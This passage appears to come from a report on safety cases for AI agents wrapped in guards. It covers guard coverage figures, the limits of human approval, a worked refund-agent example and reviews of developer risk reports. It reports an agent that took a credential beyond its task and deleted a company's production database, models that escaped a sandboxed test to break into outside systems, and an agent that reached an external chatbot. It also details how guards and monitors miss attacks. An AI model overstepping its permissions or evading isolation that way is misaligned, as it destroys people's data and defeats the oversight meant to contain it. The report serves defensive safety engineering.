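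| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls but misses more dangerous actions. "Overeager" means that the agent, in attempting to help, did more than the user had authorised. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

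*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but how much the agent was allowed to do was not. In these tasks, 81% of the unsafe actions went ahead. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the guard never checks. Of the actions it did check, the guard missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

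Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. The difference shows again that coverage depends on the mix of errors. An integrator whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should expect a result closer to the second. Coverage also depends on which actions reach the guard, because even an improved model could not catch an edit it never receives.

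In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers and published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside company ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence about the guard, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts on average without it. The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent tests, and 72 scenarios without a success would only put the attack success rate below about 4%. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, would like more independent confirmation. When other outside testers tried to defeat the guard, it missed 12% of their attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

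AI guards are not assured guards. In Claude Code, the agent and the guard both run on Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems.

### Human approval

The oldest wrapper for an agent is a message that asks the user to allow or refuse the next action. A user who reads the address and text of an email the agent is about to send could notice a mistake that no rule anticipated. But users struggle to stay that attentive when these requests arrive dozens of times a day.

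Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when they have something substantial to consider. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had also created a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

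Anthropic tested users' attention with 1,053 paid professional testers. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

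The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was about to make auto mode the default. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

A person checking commands behind the AI guard would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Together, the guard and a person would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the guard alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the guard also tended to look acceptable to people, and this positive covariance makes the two protections weaker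 together than they appear.

Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less reliable because a language model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

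Approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare and easy to understand. The other wrappers can reduce the number of requests. Progent requires approval only for expansions, and data rules can let through calls that satisfy them. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than it did under the earlier default. Fewer requests should leave people with more attention for each one, but these studies did not test whether people review each request more carefully.

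### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When its login details did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It had no permission of its own to do this, so it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete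 data.

The agent then sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one is consistent with what the agent had been working on.

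The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

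The PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced that rule. Several external measures that might have prevented the loss were also missing.

| Missing measure | What it would have done | What Railway did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before deletion | Given the owner time to cancel | Added a 48-hour delay to deletions by programs |
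| Separate protection for backups | Allowed a quick recovery | Delayed the deletion of backups as well |
| A token with narrow permissions | Led Railway's system to refuse the request | Promised to make the choice of token clearer |
| Keeping tokens out of the agent's reach | Left the agent unable to make the request | Recommended a connection for agents that stores no token on the user's computer |
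| Confirmation by a person | Given someone a chance to refuse | Announced no such requirement |

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do so. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists several levels of access, down to a single project and environment. He concedes that the process made it easy to create a token with too much access. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have been enough to save the database. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage web addresses, and the levels Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there.

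The delay is the most valuable change because it works even if nobody recognises that anything is wrong when the request arrives. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway (2026) says it extended the delay to those requests after this incident. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so two days would have been more than enough. The delay is also an assured guard in the strict sense. It takes a small amount of ordinary code, works the same way for every agent and model, and requires two extra days of storage when the deletion was intentional.

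Confirmation by a person would have been less dependable. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a user could not easily have told that it contained production data. An AI guard might have stopped the agent earlier. Anthropic's has rules against searching for unused credentials and against destructive actions that nobody requested, but it missed 17% of such overeager actions.

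A delay at one provider does not protect data elsewhere. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). A delay also does not help if an agent overwrites data or sends it to the wrong person.

Integrators can look for such gaps before an agent finds them. Zhou and Zhang recommend checking which unauthorised actions an agent could still take, as well as what it does in tests. PocketOS could have run its agent for months without seeing it delete anything, but listing every token the agent could reach and what each one permitted would have revealed the danger in an afternoon. Zhou and Zhang also describe systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials. The agent requests an operation, the user approves that particular operation, and the intermediary carries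 it out, so there is no token for the agent to find.

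## What would a safety case for a wrapped agent have to show?

One step in building a safety case is to list the tokens an agent can reach, as PocketOS could have done. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies to a particular setting. For an AI agent, the setting largely determines what the argument has to cover.

For example, an online shop might use an agent to decide on refund requests. The agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, and 1% of them are wrong, meaning the shop doesn't owe the money. A guard stops 98% of the wrong refunds and 1% of the correct ones. No refund can exceed $100. These figures are illustrative, and the shop would need a real one for each.

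### The use and its hazards

The case begins with a description of the agent's job and its limits. The shop's agent may refund purchases made by the logged-in customer, but it may not change prices, grant credit or look up anyone else's orders. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this comes first because a specific purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms, estimate their size and work out how dependable the system has to be, which they can't do from general qualities of the model.

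The shop then lists the hazards and writes a constraint for each one that the guard can check.

| Hazard | Constraint | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gets back more than they paid | All refunds on an order together stay within its price and the $100 cap | A short program |
| The money goes to the wrong person | Refunds go only to the original payment method | A short program |
| The shop pays for goods it never got back | The warehouse has recorded the return | A short program |
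| The customer falsely reports damage | The description and photograph fit the order | An AI model or a person |
| A customer who is owed a refund never gets one | Any request still open after three days goes to a person | A timer |

The cap applies to the whole order because an agent could otherwise evade it by splitting a $300 refund into three payments. The timer is needed because a guard that only blocks actions cannot make the agent issue a refund.

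False damage reports are the hardest to deal with. Bloomfield and Rushby note that fault tolerance depends on well-defined requirements, because without them a guard cannot recognise an error. The requirement that the vase really arrived broken is easy to state but hard to check from a photograph. The shop could keep damage claims away from the agent, or accept that its protection against false claims depends on AI.

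### A guard that the agent cannot bypass or alter

Every refund has to pass through the guard. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the guard the only credential that the payment provider accepts, so that the agent can request a refund but not issue one. The guard should also run under a separate account, and the agent should not be able to change the guard's rules and logs or the records that the guard relies on. If the agent can mark a parcel as returned, for example, it can satisfy the warehouse rule when no parcel has come back.

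To support this claim, the shop can list every credential the agent can reach and try to pay a refund by other routes. Each night it can compare the provider's payments with the guard's approvals. A payment without an approval means there is a way around the guard.

Such a route may run through a service that nobody thinks of as an exit. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, was running a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models wrote files to an internal service for software packages to pass messages between agents that should have been separate. They also used the service to reach the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

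### Evidence of coverage

The 98% has to be measured on errors that this agent makes on this shop's requests. The shop can run a trial in which the agent and the guard decide as usual, but staff check every proposed refund before any money is paid out. In 25 days the agent proposes 50,000 refunds, about 500 of them wrong. If the guard passes ten of those 500, it has missed 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%.

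At three minutes per refund, the trial takes 2,500 hours of work. Checking a sample takes much less time but finds few errors, because only about one in 4,900 of the refunds that the guard passes is wrong. Someone who checked 100 of these a day would find a missed error about once every seven weeks.

The trial will also overstate the guard's coverage if the staff overlook the same false claims as the guard. It includes only customers who wrote in during those 25 days. To test the guard against fraud, the shop needs people to try to deceive the agent and to change their approach when the guard stops them.

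### Stopping and undoing

When the guard flags a refund, it holds the payment and passes the request to a member of staff. This is a safe state for the shop because no money leaves. The customer has to wait, which does little harm if staff answer within a day but more if the request sits in a queue for a month.

Refunds should also wait if the guard fails. OpenAI applies this principle to its research models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company can halt them from a central "Control Room", and that their output also stops if the Control Room becomes unavailable.

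Once a refund has reached a customer's bank, the shop may never get the money back. A one-day delay before payment would let staff cancel refunds they recognise as wrong, but only if someone reviews the refunds during that day.

### The residual risk and its uncertainty

With the shop's figures, the agent proposes 20 wrong refunds a day. The guard stops 19.6 of them and lets 0.4 through, or about two every five days. It also stops 19.8 of the 1,980 correct refunds. Staff receive about 40 requests a day, half of which the guard should have passed. Because each refund is capped at $100, the expected loss is at most $40 a day, or $14,600 a year.

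Ten misses in a 25-day trial are consistent with a true average of 0.19 to 0.74 a day, which puts the bound on the expected loss between $19 and $74 a day. The trial counts errors that got past both the agent and the guard, so this range doesn't depend on assuming that they fail independently. The shop should decide before the trial how much it is willing to lose. If its limit is $100 a day, the whole range is acceptable.

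The calculation assumes that staff reject every wrong refund the guard sends them. If they approve one in ten, about two more wrong refunds go out each day. That is five times as many as the guard misses, so the shop would gain more from improving the staff's reviews than from improving the guard.

An average is also a poor guide to losses on a day when fraudsters discover a story that always gets past the guard. Five hundred such claims at $100 each would cost $50,000. The shop therefore needs a daily limit on total refunds, set slightly above the total for its busiest normal day. When refunds reach that limit, the agent stops until someone has looked at the payments.

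### If errors cluster on hard cases

Suppose the shop avoids the long trial by planting errors in randomly chosen refunds, and finds that the guard stops 98% of the planted errors. But one refund in ten is hard, perhaps because the customer used a voucher or returned only part of an order, and the agent makes most of its real errors on these.

| | Ordinary refunds | Hard refunds | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
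| Proposed per day | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong per day | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Share of wrong refunds that the guard stops | 99.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Wrong refunds that pass per day | 0.02 | 2.48 | 2.5 |

Coverage of the planted errors was 98% because nine in ten of them were in ordinary refunds. Coverage of the agent's real errors is 87.5%, which raises the bound on the expected loss from $40 to $250 a day.

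If a program can recognise the hard refunds, for instance by the voucher, the shop can send all 200 to staff. This lowers the bound to about $2 a day, but staff then handle about 220 requests instead of about 40. Or the shop can let the agent pay hard refunds only up to $20, which gives a bound of about $52. Neither remedy requires a better model or guard, but the shop has to know where the errors are.

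### If the agent may also delete accounts

Now suppose the agent can permanently delete customers' accounts. It proposes 50 deletions a day, with the same error rate and coverage as before. One wrong deletion gets through every 100 days, or three or four a year. Wrong deletions are far rarer than wrong refunds, but no cap limits the harm. A customer might lose years of purchase records, and the shop would lose the order history that its guard uses to check refunds.

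The shop might decide to accept one wrong deletion in ten years. The agent would propose about 1,825 wrong deletions in that time, so the guard would have to stop all but one of them. To show this with 95% confidence, the shop would need to see the guard stop about 5,500 proposed wrong deletions without a miss. At one every two days, that would take 30 years.

The shop is better off changing what the agent can do. The agent could close an account, which hides it and notifies the customer. A conventional program would then delete the data 30 days later unless someone objects. To reach the target, customers or staff would have to reverse about 97% of the wrong closures within the 30 days. Customers who rarely read the shop's emails may not notice a closure, so this figure needs evidence too. If the shop can't get that evidence, a person should decide on deletions, or the agent should not have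 the tool.

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly consider some learning by doing acceptable for new technology where some failures are tolerable, but not for systems whose risks are existential, irreversible or otherwise of high consequence to society. A deleted account is much less serious than the risks they had in mind, but its owner cannot learn from the loss in the way the shop can learn from a wrong $30 refund.

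### When to review the case

When the model version changes, the shop has to measure the agent's error rate and the guard's coverage again, though the limits on order totals and payment methods remain valid. New instructions to the agent can have as much effect as a new model, and adding a tool requires a new list of hazards. If the shop changes its policy and raises the cap from $100 to $500, the bound on its expected loss rises to $200 a day even though the software is the same.

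Some changes come from outside, as when a new product line brings unfamiliar requests or fraudsters exchange tips. A change in the number of refunds the guard stops can be a warning sign. The number averages about 40 a day, and chance alone would rarely take it below 20 or above 60. A jump could mean the agent has become worse or someone is attacking it. A fall could mean the agent has improved or the guard is missing more, and the only way to tell which is to check the refunds that passed.

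### How much credit the model should get

The $40 figure already relies on evidence that the agent is right 99% of the time. If the shop instead assumed that every refund the agent proposed was wrong, a guard with 98% coverage would pass 40 wrong refunds a day, and the bound would be $4,000, a hundred times higher.

Researchers disagree about how far a safety case should rely on such evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from pure "dependability" cases, which rely entirely on what surrounds the AI components, to pure "trustworthiness" cases, which trust those components fully on the basis of careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. They favour the dependability end, with weak assumptions about the AI and an assured guard behind any guard that itself uses AI.

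In their position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They argue that a language model produces its useful answers and its false ones in the same way. They also observe that designers tend to rely more on the model's own trustworthiness as AI takes over more of a system, so the systems where AI does the most have the least protection from conventional safeguards.

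The case for giving credit to the model's training is strongest for general-purpose products. Nobody can list all the hazards of an assistant that will do anything a customer asks, so an external guard has few clear rules to enforce, while the training applies wherever the model is used. Training can also work well. In Anthropic's tests of planted instructions, its latest models resisted nearly all of them without a guard, a better rate than many guards achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit when done well.

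Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" would have a program prove mathematically that a system meets a safety specification, given a model of the world around it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals speculative. For the refund agent, engineers could probably prove that refunds on an order never exceed its price, but this requires a proof only about the payment software, not the AI. Proving that the agent never pays a false damage claim would require a model of what happened to the vase.

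The disagreement matters less for the shop than it appears. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks, and a wrong refund of up to $100 is an everyday risk. If the model and the customers stay much the same, a 25-day trial can justify claiming an error rate of about 1%, but not the rate that permanent deletion would require. For deletions, the shop should rely almost entirely on the 30-day delay rather than on the model.

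### How developers use safety cases

AI developers have begun to write documents of this kind, mostly about their models and operations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: the model's alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. Before a model moves to the next stage of use, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 summarises which protections OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage.

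| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Release to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI thus relies more on the model's alignment as the model gets closer to customers. During research, the company does not yet consider alignment sufficient to prevent harm on its own. After release, it has to rely on alignment more because isolation is no longer practical. The model has passed more tests by then, but it is also exposed to far more people who want to misuse it.

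One incident shows how long it can take to stop a model after detecting a problem. On 20 September an agent in training used a weakness in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. The Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't reduce the time people take to give the order. The automatic stop is therefore more important, because jobs now end without an order if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

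OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It expects it will be hard to make this documentation as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

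Anthropic has published risk reports since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe. The August 2026 report raises the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, though *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes those two parts as less formal. An integrator can't use a rating like "low" to calculate residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have started exploring how to estimate residual risk from tests of safeguards, accounting for how the safeguards work together.

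Even with numbers, these documents would address a different question from the shop's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with what it calls systemic risks, which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes as scenarios in which a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The refund agent's losses, at $40 a day, would be far smaller. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should write safety cases, but explicitly left out the companies that build products on their models. A shop therefore has to write its own. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to help by giving such companies access to their safety evidence and ways to connect external checks.

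### What outside reviewers say

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low. But it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which casts doubt on whether that trigger in the safety case worked.

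A review's value depends partly on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust.

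Reviewers who test a guard directly can find faults that documents do not show. METR found several new vulnerabilities when it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such rules respond to a real concern, as Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports widespread questions about outside evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

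In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, finds the companies' claims about losing control of AI too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks outside groups should spend more of their effort producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views.

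Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making the pace of AI development depend on safety cases, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover also argues that, under strong pressure to let development continue, auditors would probably approve dangerous models based on unprincipled judgements, and companies would carry on with the auditors' approval.

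This objection is serious for a safety case about a model that might help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, because no payment cap limits those harms and nobody can run a trial to count them. It is much weaker against the refund agent, because the shop can count and limit wrong payments. But it would also apply to the shop if the only evidence for letting the agent delete accounts were that the agent had not yet deleted the wrong one.
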